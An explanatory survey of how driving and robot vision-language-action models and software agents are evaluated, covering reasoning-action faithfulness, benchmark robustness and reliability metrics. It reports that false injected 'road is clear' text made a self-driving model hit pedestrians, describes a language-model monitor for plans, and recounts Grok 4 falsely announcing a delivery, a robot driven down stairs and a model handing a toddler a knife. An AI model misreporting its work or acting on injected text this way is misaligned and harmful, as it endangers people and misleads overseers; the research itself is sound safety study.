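The text clearly affects ORION's path, but the meaning of the text doesn't seem to. Shuffling the words made almost no difference, and a single repeated word had a larger effect than sensible sentences. The text that made ORION brake described a clear road and advised keeping speed. False warnings made the car go faster. In closed-loop driving, a false pedestrian warning raised its average speed from 6.5 to 8.2 m/s over three runs. So ORION's words and actions probably match because both depend on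 the same images.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the stated reasoning. The next table gives results for the same street, from seven runs of each kind. The closed-loop column compares how far the car had travelled after 5.9 seconds with the distance in an undisturbed run, and includes 95% intervals.

| Replacement text | Planned distance, next 2 s | Distance driven after 5.9 s |
|---|---|---|
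| Its own text, put back | 0.00 m | −0.6 m (−1.2 to 0.0) |
| The road is clear, accelerate | +0.08 m | +0.2 m (−0.6 to 1.1) |
| Stop for a pedestrian | −0.35 m | −14.9 m (−21.9 to −7.9) |
| Stop for a stationary car | −0.39 m | −20.1 m (−23.0 to −17.1) |

A false warning about a nonexistent car shortened each plan by less than half a metre, but the effect grew in closed loop. The self-driving car entered each cycle slower than it would have without the warning, received the warning again and slowed further. After 5.9 seconds, it was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

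Telling the model to accelerate had little effect on this street. But on an empty suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four undisturbed trials, and its reasoning traces mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. With the "accelerate" text, it finished the route all four times.

The two warnings shortened R1's plans by only 0.04 and 0.07 metres. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning in version 1.5, which rewarded agreement between reasoning and action. That is plausible, but version 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison can't show which change caused the difference.

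### A false all-clear

In the most worrying test, Alpamayo 1.5 faced a real obstacle while the replacement text repeatedly described the road as clear. The car always stopped without that text.

| Obstacle | Collisions with the false text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 trials |
| Pedestrian in the centre of the lane | 3 of 4 trials |
| Stopped car blocking the lane | 0 of 4 trials |

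Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override what the cameras show when an obstacle is hard to see, but not when it fills the view. The results fit this explanation. All seven collisions involved pedestrians, which would have only about a 1% chance of happening if the type of obstacle made no difference. But the pedestrian's position changed the number of collisions by only one, which is no evidence of an effect. The model stopped for the car in all four trials, but that doesn't show it always will. Even with a true collision rate of 60%, it would stop in all four trials about once in 40 attempts.

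The test was also severe because the researchers inserted the same false text in every cycle. A model that writes its own traces gets new images each cycle and may correct an earlier mistake.

A bigger caveat is that NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real camera images, not for CARLA. Licensing restrictions prevented Nguyen and colleagues from testing it on real images. Artificial images probably make its vision less reliable and give the text more influence, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the effect sizes as upper bounds. This caveat doesn't apply to ORION, whose training data came from CARLA.

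### The same question on real images

A later study, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026), reduces this uncertainty by testing the Alpamayo models on 349 recorded events from NVIDIA's own dataset. The researchers edited each model's reasoning trace and measured how far its planned path moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, because rewording a sentence can move the path slightly even when the sentence's meaning stays the same.

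Reversing the decision in the trace moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did. Blacking out the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, so the edit had about 19% as much effect. Manalu and colleagues call the connection between the reasoning and the path weak. But blacking out the cameras removes nearly all the model's information about the road, and the edit moved the end of the planned path by 2.1 metres. This supports the finding that the meaning of the text influences Alpamayo 1.5, although images matter much more.

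VLADriveBench also tested ORION, on a different set of recordings. Replacing ORION's decision with the opposite one had no more effect than a paraphrase, which agrees with the CARLA results.

In a smaller test, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasoning, and the model's path didn't change. The test used only one scene, though, and the stopped-car trials above show that text can have no effect in one scene and a large effect in another.

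Manalu and colleagues also compared stated directions with planned ones. When Alpamayo 1.5 stated a move to the left or right in its trace, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. The true match is probably better, because the researchers judged the side from the path's end point without accounting for bends in the road. By that measure, the nudge around the rubbish bin would count as a contradiction. AutoVLA, one of the models in the turning tests, matched in 66 of 74 scenes. But deleting all its reasoning moved its path more than reversing the decision did, so AutoVLA is another case where a good match is weak evidence that the reasoning caused the path.

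In a further test, VLADriveBench took an object mentioned in a trace, erased it from the camera images, and ran the model again. The new traces no longer mentioned the object, but the path didn't always follow them. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 changed "nudge right" to "nudge left" after the object disappeared, while its path stayed about the same.

### When the cameras fail

If the trace and the path depend on the same images, a damaged image could change both. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested this on Alpamayo R1 in 1,996 recorded scenarios. They altered the images in eight ways, adding one of four levels of noise or two levels of fog, or making the images too dark or too bright. They then compared each trace and path with those from the clean images.

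| Trace after the disturbance | Cases | Reported change in path | Typical gap at each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10,525 | 4.1 m | 0.5 m |
| Changed | 5,443 | 21.8 m | 2.7 m |

According to the paper's formula, the reported figures are the square root of the sum of the squared gaps at all 64 points of a path. Dividing by √64, or 8, gives the typical gap in the last column. The path still changed about five times as much when the trace changed. But the paper's 5-metre threshold for an unsafe change corresponds to only about 0.6 metres per point, much less than the departure across several lanes that Priyadershi and Frtunikj say it could mean.

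The researchers describe the link as correlational, since fog could affect the words and the path separately. Some of the link could also come from random number generation. They reset the generator before every run, but a trace of a different length may use more or fewer random numbers, and the action expert would then start from different noise.

A changed trace could still be useful as an alarm for large path changes. Across all eight disturbances, it would have caught 65% of them, with false alarms in 10% of the other cases. With the heaviest noise, it caught 63%, but false alarms rose to 27%. The method needs a clean image for comparison, which a car in fog doesn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing traces from one moment to the next instead, but they haven't tested this.

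The wording of a single trace gives little warning that the image was bad. In one case, heavy image noise changed a trace about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead into one about continuing because nothing needed attention. The second trace sounds just as confident as the first, so an engineer who read only the second would have no reason to suspect a problem with the image.

### When a passenger gives the instructions

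*Language2Drive* applies the same kind of test to a passenger's instructions. It runs the same scene twice with different instructions to check whether they change what the model does. For example, at a junction where turning left and going straight are both safe, the model is told to turn left in one run and to go straight in the other. A model that always turns left succeeds in 50% of individual runs but never in both runs of a pair.

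Most successes in the simulator were one-sided in this way. For the main models tested in CARLA, *Language2Drive* reports that 93.2% of successful runs had no successful counterpart under the opposite instruction. In reconstructed real scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions or road departures and a driving score of 97, but it completed no pairs.

No model in CARLA completed both halves of a pair with all three wordings of the instructions. A high driving score is poor evidence that a car will do what its passenger asks. But a failed pair doesn't prove that the model ignored the instruction, because it may have attempted the manoeuvre and failed.

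Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) found in *ReasonBreak* that corrupted text inputs can change both the reasoning and the path of Alpamayo models, but that the two changes are only weakly related. A normal-looking reasoning trace is therefore little assurance that the path is normal.

### Faithful or robust

Reasoning that steers a car can also pass on its mistakes. A false "road is clear" led Alpamayo 1.5 to hit pedestrians it would otherwise have stopped for. This is a practical concern because a third of the traces in Yu and colleagues' sample were unreliable. Withholding the text from the action expert, as TacitVLA does in the previous section, prevents such collisions, but the text then can't explain why a collision happened.

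ORION ignores what its reasoning says, so the text doesn't explain its driving, but the text can still disturb the car's path. A false warning won't make ORION brake, but a long string of meaningless text will.

Developers can seek a compromise by limiting how strongly the trace affects the path, as Seo and Joa did with their adjustable weight. In one of their scenes, the trace was correct, but at full weight it produced a plan that ran far ahead of the recorded drive. Reducing the weight helped, but doing so also makes the trace a less complete explanation, because more of the path then comes from something other than the stated reason.

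Training can also reward faithfulness directly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) adds a learned critic's score to a reward for accurate paths. But a model can earn a reward for agreement between its text and its path either by following the text or by learning to write text that fits the path it would have planned anyway. Distinguishing the two requires an intervention like Nguyen and colleagues'.

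A monitor can also check each plan before the car follows it. Yu and colleagues built one that gives a language model the trace, the planned path and the path's position relative to the lane. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, it detected 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged four of the 74 matching paths. It also flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones.

The other two unsafe paths matched their traces, so even a perfect mismatch detector would have missed them. It would also miss the collisions in Nguyen and colleagues' safety test, where the text called for acceleration and the car kept going and hit the pedestrian. Preventing those collisions requires checking the trace against the scene, which Yu and colleagues did by hand.

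## Household robots: language models in charge and robot policies under changed conditions

A household robot has to decide what to do and then move well enough to do it. Companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind divide this work between two models. A language model, the *orchestrator*, plans, talks to people and chooses the next step. A vision-language-action model (VLA), the *executor*, turns a step such as "pick up the cup" into movements. If the robot fails to bring the cup, either model could have caused the failure, so testing them separately is useful.

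### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the orchestrator, the language model that chooses the robot's commands. The researchers, from Andon Labs, used a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. At each step, the model received images and a map, wrote out its reasoning and chose one command, such as driving forward, going to a point on the map, taking a photograph, waiting or sending a message. Ordinary navigation software avoided obstacles, and people put things on the tray. The robot needed almost no motor skill, so most failures came from planning, perception or judgement.

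The researchers split an office delivery into five parts and also tested a whole delivery. Each model attempted each task five times. For comparison, three people operated the robot through a web page with the same commands, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance. The table gives completion rates in percent.

| Task | What the robot must do | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini ER 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
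|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Go to the exit and approach the packages | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Infer | Identify the package likely to contain butter | 100 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Absence | Notice that the user has left their desk, then ask or keep looking | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | Stay until the user confirms taking the butter | 67 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
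| Plan | Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole delivery | Collect the butter, deliver it and return to the charger | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | | 95 | 40 | 27 | 37 | 30 | 23 | 7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had only one more success than Claude Opus 4.1, 12 out of 30 against 11. The gap between the models and the human operators is much too large to be chance. However, the models' failures on the "wait" task may be partly due to the task itself, because the human operators sometimes failed it too.

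One of Claude Opus 4.1's failures came in the "infer" task, where one of three packages was a paper bag with a label about keeping food chilled. The model noticed the bag and tried to get a better view. It turned the robot 45 degrees to the right, wrote that it had overshot, and then turned left by 90 degrees twice, which left the robot facing 135 degrees to the left of its starting direction. The model wrote "I'm lost!" and headed back to base without answering, so it failed the task even though it had picked out the right bag. A random guess would have passed a third of the time.

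Grok 4 failed the "wait" task differently. It sent the message "Butter delivered at your location!" and six seconds later returned the robot to its charger. Nobody had confirmed taking the butter, which was presumably still on the tray.

Claude Opus 4.1 passed the "plan" task three times out of five, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, regardless of walls. After enough failed attempts, the robot had drifted around the corner and was close enough to reach the kitchen in one move.

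The whole delivery was easier in some ways than its parts because it had no 4-metre limit and a model could pass without noticing an absent user. Four models could therefore complete it twice in five attempts even though none ever passed the "absence" task.

Because Butter-Bench uses a robot without arms, it leaves out a large part of an orchestrator's job. A robot that handles objects will sometimes drop a cup or close its gripper on nothing, and the orchestrator then has to notice and change the plan. Butter-Bench also covers only one robot in one office, and it still requires some motor skill. In one unplanned incident, a model moved the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them for a warning and drove it over the edge.

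### What newer models can do

The six models in Butter-Bench date from 2025, and later models are far more capable. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not control a robot dog without human help because it got stuck trying to connect to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 could do alone everything that teams of Anthropic employees had managed with the dog, about 20 times faster than the fastest team.

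Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested current language models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. With no separate executor, the models had to control the robot themselves, partly by writing code. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice runs, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

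GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test runs, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. In every navigation run, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. However, the models got only five dishes into the rack across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, describes a similar split in another simulated test. Four language models beat dedicated robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four trailed a dedicated policy on tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a pot but gripped it badly, then lifted it correctly when prompted to hold the handles. The harness also affected results. The system put a block into a box in all four layouts tested when it had a record of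 its earlier actions, but in only two without that record. In both failures it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful placement.

A robot that plans and moves better can still show poor judgement. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written questions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in their written answers. As robot controllers, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these rates don't apply to ordinary homes. But the comparison shows that written answers alone are not a reliable measure of a robot's safety.

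### LIBERO and its near-perfect scores

The other half of the robot, the executor, has its own benchmarks. Many VLAs for robot arms have a score on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. Developers train a model on demonstrations of the tasks, then test it on the same tasks, usually 50 times each. The four main suites contain ten tasks each:

- Spatial varies where the objects are.
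- Object varies which object the arm must move.
- Goal keeps the scene the same and varies the instruction.
- Long combines several steps.

Scores are now close to the maximum. *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an average of 97.6%, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% for its own model and 98.6% for the best competitor. Over 2,000 runs, the 0.4-point difference between ΔWAM and that competitor would be eight runs.

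Test scenes closely resemble the demonstrations. If the bowl is always in nearly the same place, an arm can succeed by repeating a learned movement. Researchers can check for this by changing one thing at a time.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tests robot policies by changing the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction or the task itself. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the procedure as 200 runs for each combination of task suite and change, with 20 runs for each of ten tasks. Models that scored above 90% on the original tasks scored as low as 0% under the changed conditions. Some made the same grasping movement even after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object, and produced the same actions when the researchers scrambled the instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* concludes that scores above 90% "largely reflect rote memorization".

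### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) makes seven kinds of change to the original tasks. The table shows the success rates of OpenVLA, an early open VLA, and OpenVLA-OFT, a version with improved fine-tuning. Their developers reported 76.5% and 97.1%, respectively, on the unchanged tasks.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8 | 56.4 |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5 | 31.9 |
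| Wording of the instruction | 23.0 | 79.5 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 88.7 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 |
| Image noise | 15.2 | 75.8 |
| Layout of objects | 28.5 | 74.2 |
| All changes | 15.6 | 69.6 |

OpenVLA-OFT performed well with new backgrounds and lighting but failed about two thirds of the time when the arm started in a different pose. A memorised movement would be expected to fail this way, because the same sequence of motions from a different start ends in the wrong place. The camera result could instead occur because a policy has learned how image positions correspond to arm positions for one fixed camera, and that relationship no longer holds when the camera moves. Training with more camera positions would address this dependence on one camera but not necessarily the memorisation.

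The language score of 79.5% is weak evidence that a model follows instructions, because rewording doesn't affect a model that ignores them. The results for separate suites suggest that OpenVLA-OFT was ignoring instructions. With reworded instructions, it succeeded in 99.0% of runs in the Object suite but only 53.2% in the Goal suite. All ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so the model needs the instruction to identify the task. In the Object suite, the objects on the table may be enough to identify it. In further tests, *LIBERO-Plus* also found that models tended to ignore instructions. Paired instructions for the same scene, as in *Language2Drive*, would be a better test.

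Newer models perform better under changed conditions. ΔWAM's model scored 87.8% across all seven kinds of change and 96.2% with a new starting pose, though new camera positions and large rearrangements of the scene remained difficult. "Rote memorisation" is therefore too strong a description of the best current models.

They still lose a good deal of performance, however. *RoboSeed* (2026) trained the model ABot-M0 only on the standard LIBERO tasks, then ran it on both LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. Its success rate fell from 96.75% on LIBERO to 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus, so it failed about six times as often. The comparison covers 10,030 altered scenes, so chance can't explain the fall. Because LIBERO-Plus is public, developers can now train for its particular changes, and a high score on it may not carry over to a kitchen that differs in other ways.

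### Blind comparisons on real robots

Success rates from real robots are hard to compare between laboratories. An arm that succeeds 80% of the time with large cups under bright lights may be worse than one that succeeds 60% of the time with wine glasses in a dim room. Standardising the room, the lights and the cups would help, but it would limit the test to one set of conditions.

*RoboArena* (2025) standardises the comparison instead. Evaluators choose their own task and scene, run two policies on them without knowing which is which, and record which one did better. Both policies face the same objects and lighting, so a difficult scene doesn't count against only one of them. Hiding the policies' names prevents evaluators from favouring a famous model.

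Seven institutions took part and compared seven policies. A common way to turn such results into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which the website Chatbot Arena uses for chatbots. Each policy gets a strength, and the probability that policy A beats policy B is

A's strength ÷ (A's strength + B's strength)

Suppose policy A beats policy B in 30 of 40 comparisons, and B beats policy C in 20 of 30. The first result fits a strength ratio of 3 to 1, and the second a ratio of 2 to 1. A is then 6 times as strong as C, so A should beat C in about 86% (6/7) of comparisons, even if nobody has compared them directly. With many policies, the results rarely fit perfectly, so a program finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

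*RoboColosseum* (2026) reports 612 comparisons between seven policies, an average of about 29 for each of the 21 possible pairs. The resulting ranking was closer to a reference ranking from exhaustive testing than rankings from conventional single-site tests were. This is good evidence for the method, though seven is a small number of policies.

Assigning each policy a single strength is also a simplification. Policy A may be better at folding towels and policy C at stacking cups, in which case the ranking depends on which tasks evaluators choose. All the tests used the same type of robot arm. Because evaluators chose their own tasks, it is difficult to isolate the effect of, say, a new camera position. LIBERO-Plus can isolate that effect, but only in simulation.

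Rankings also don't measure how well the top system performs. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot benchmarks into an index in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. GPT-6.2 Astra leads π0, a VLA that was the best policy in the index in October 2024, by about 800 points, or odds of roughly 100 to 1. Yet on the hardest tasks of one benchmark with real robots, the top language model fully completes only about one in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in tokens. Playground has an interest in the subject because it sells robot evaluations, but these figures do not make the robots look good.

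### What 20 trials can show

Real-robot trials are slow, so many studies run only 10 or 20 per task. If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, its observed success rate p is 0.8, but the true rate could be quite different. One standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, for n trials is

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n), with z = 1.96

With 16 successes in 20 trials, the confidence interval for the success rate is (0.896 ± 0.200) ÷ 1.192, or roughly 58% to 92%. The robot's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%.

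A rival robot that succeeds in 12 of 20 trials has an interval of about 39% to 78%, which overlaps considerably with the first robot's interval. If both robots had a true success rate of 70%, their results would still differ by four or more successes in over a fifth of such comparisons. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side of 80% takes roughly 250 trials.

Twenty trials per task are enough to show a large difference in success rates. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra, controlling a robot arm, put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are about 76% to 99% and 3% to 30%, so the second task is clearly much harder for the model.

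Five trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate. By the same formula, a score of 40% in one Butter-Bench task, or two successes in five, is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 77%. The "absence" result is firmer because all six models failed all five times. Treating these as 30 similar trials gives an upper limit of about 11% for the true success rate.

All these intervals are valid only if the trials are independent and run under the conditions that matter. Two hundred trials with one cup on one table would give a narrow interval for that setup, but could badly overestimate how well the robot would do in somebody's kitchen.

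### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Robot demonstrations, like recordings of human driving, rarely show how to recover from the policy's own mistakes. *π*0.6* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, trains a VLA on demonstrations, human corrections and its own attempts. But many of those attempts are poor, and copying them would teach the robot to repeat its errors.

The training method, called RECAP, first trains a second network to estimate how well a task is going. Suppose this network estimates that a robot making coffee needs another 60 seconds. Five seconds later, the estimate should be 55. If it is 50, the last action went better than expected, and the program labels it "positive". If the robot has fumbled the cup and the estimate is 70, the program labels the action "negative".

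The VLA then learns to predict the recorded actions together with their labels. When the robot is running, the program supplies the "positive" label, so the VLA produces the kind of action that went with good progress. *ExToken* (2026) explains that this lets the method use flawed attempts while still training by imitation, without the policy-gradient methods usually used in reinforcement learning. Developers can then collect new attempts and repeat the process.

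Physical Intelligence tested the method on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso with a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled *throughput* (successful completions per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate.

Much of that gain probably came from speed. For example, halving a 20% failure rate would raise the success rate from 80% to 90%, which increases throughput by only an eighth. To double throughput, the robot would also have to make about 1.8 times as many attempts per hour. Speed is valuable in a café, but someone who wants a robot to carry glasses would care more about the failure rate. The gains were also on tasks the robots had practised, so they don't show how well the robots would cope with changes like those in LIBERO-Plus.

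### Testing a policy in generated video

Thousands of real trials would settle many of these questions, but few laboratories can afford them. A learned video model, often called a *world model*, is a cheaper way to test a policy. It receives the current camera images and the robot's next movements, and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to those images with new movements, as in a closed-loop driving simulator, but nobody has to program the physics of objects such as towels.

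In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team used a version of the company's Veo video model to simulate tests of its robot policy. The team tested eight versions of the policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulated tests predicted well how the versions would rank, both in familiar scenes and in scenes with new objects or backgrounds. They also predicted which kinds of change would reduce performance the most.

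Ranking policies is easier than predicting their success rates. If three policies actually succeed 50, 60 and 70% of the time and the video test gives 30, 40 and 50%, the test ranks them correctly but underestimates each rate by 20 points. A developer could use such a test to choose which version to try on a real robot, but would still need real trials to find out how often it drops a glass. Contact is a particular worry, because a video of a gripper closing on a glass can look right even if the real glass would have slipped.

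## Software agents: succeeding once, succeeding every time, and tests that can be trusted

A software agent can repeat a task a hundred times without risking physical damage, so researchers can measure how consistently it succeeds much more easily than they can with a robot. Consistency matters in jobs such as customer service, where an agent that handles nine refunds correctly and sends the tenth to the wrong account causes real trouble. But repeated runs are only useful if the test itself is sound, and many tests of software agents have had serious faults.

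### A simulated customer and a database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests how well agents serve simulated customers. A language model plays the customer from written instructions, such as to exchange a pair of shoes for a larger size. The agent gets the company's rules and tools for reading and changing a database. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the state a correct agent would have left it in.

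The retail part has 115 tasks and a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. According to *CAST* (2026), seven of its 15 tools can change the database. The airline part has 50 tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the instructions leave only one correct outcome under the rules, so the agent can word its messages however it likes and the grading stays simple. But the check misses anything that doesn't change the database. An agent that reads out another customer's address and then exchanges the shoes correctly would still pass.

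A successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools. To restore a phone's data connection, for instance, the agent may have to talk the customer through changing a setting that the agent can't access. Another extension, τ-trait, varies the customers' personalities and adds telehealth tasks.

### pass^k and pass@k

Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k*, which requires all k attempts to succeed. The older measure *pass@k* is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, then

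pass^k = pᵏ and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A benchmark averages these values over its tasks. Suppose it has two tasks, and an agent succeeds at one with probability 1.0 and at the other with probability 0.8.

| Attempts (k) | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.58 | Almost 1 |

If an agent always succeeds at one task and succeeds at another 80% of the time, its average success rate is 0.9. Its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, averaged over the two tasks, is (1 + 0.8⁸) ÷ 2 = 0.58. Raising the average success rate to the eighth power gives 0.43, which is wrong because only one of the tasks ever fails. Testers therefore need repeated runs of each task to calculate pass^k, because the average success rate is not enough.

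The usual estimate of pass^k for a task is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6.

The right measure depends on what happens to failed attempts. A programmer who asks for eight versions of a function and keeps the one that passes the tests benefits from a high pass@8. An agent serving customers gets only one attempt with each, and the company needs it to succeed with the next eight customers as well.

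In 2024, the best agents Yao and colleagues tested, such as one using GPT-4o, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and pass^8 in retail was below 25%. Scores have risen a great deal since then. In *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), OpenAI reported 98.7% on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. With that average, pass^8 could be anywhere from 90%, if every task fails equally often, to 98.7%, if the same few tasks fail every time. The telecom tasks differ from the 2024 ones, so the difference between the two scores isn't an exact measure of the improvement.

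### Has reliability kept up with average success?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) examined this question with 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. They borrowed four properties from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous, and measured them on τ-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing and handling files.

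| Property | How they measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Outcomes varied between runs in all models |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models coped with failing tools, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Confidence became more realistic on average, but often didn't separate successes from failures |
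| Severity of failure | Had a language model look for rule violations in each run | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The difference between the two findings on predictability matters in practice. An agent that succeeds at 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly *calibrated*. But its confidence doesn't help a person decide which tasks to check, because it is the same for successes and failures.

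Rabanser and colleagues combined the first three properties into one reliability score. They kept severity separate because averaging it in could hide the catastrophes caused by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time. Over 24 months, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while average success rose much more.

Part of that gap comes from how they define reliability. For a task with success rate p, the consistency of outcomes is

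consistency = (2p − 1)²

This consistency measure equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that improves from p = 0.1 to p = 0.9 has a consistency of 0.64 at both points, although its chance of five successes in a row rises from almost zero to 59%. Rabanser and colleagues chose measures that don't depend on average success because a weak but predictable agent can still be useful if its users know which tasks not to give it. Their result shows that newer agents still vary from run to run, but customers may be better off with them. The robustness measures for failing tools and changed formats were also close to their maximum, so that part of the score had little room to rise.

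An agent needs to be more reliable when nobody reviews its work. A coding assistant that gets 90% of tasks right can save a programmer time, but an agent with the same success rate would be a poor choice for issuing refunds unattended.

### METR's time horizon

The evaluator METR measures agents by the difficulty of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the *50% time horizon* as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and runs each agent six times on every task. It then fits a curve of this form:

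probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ˢ)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and s controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task length in human time, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. At 80% success, its horizon was only 25 minutes, according to the forum user tdo (2025), who reported METR's results in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures give s ≈ 0.81. If the same curve held up to 99% success, GPT-5's horizon there would be about half a minute.

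METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The shape of the curve is also doubtful for such short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks become only slightly harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

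A 50% threshold also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks each have a 50% success rate, pass^8 is about 33%. An agent with a 50% chance at every task would have the same horizon but a pass^8 of 0.4%. GPT-5 would be far more useful to someone who can learn which tasks it handles.

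### The November 2026 figures

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

Fewer 80% horizons are available for recent models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, gave none. METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons had followed very similar trends. If the 50% horizon were still 5.5 times the 80% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. This estimate is rough because the tasks have changed.

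The growth rate is more certain than any single time horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's earlier task set had few tasks that were hard enough, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

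The human completion times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower time horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

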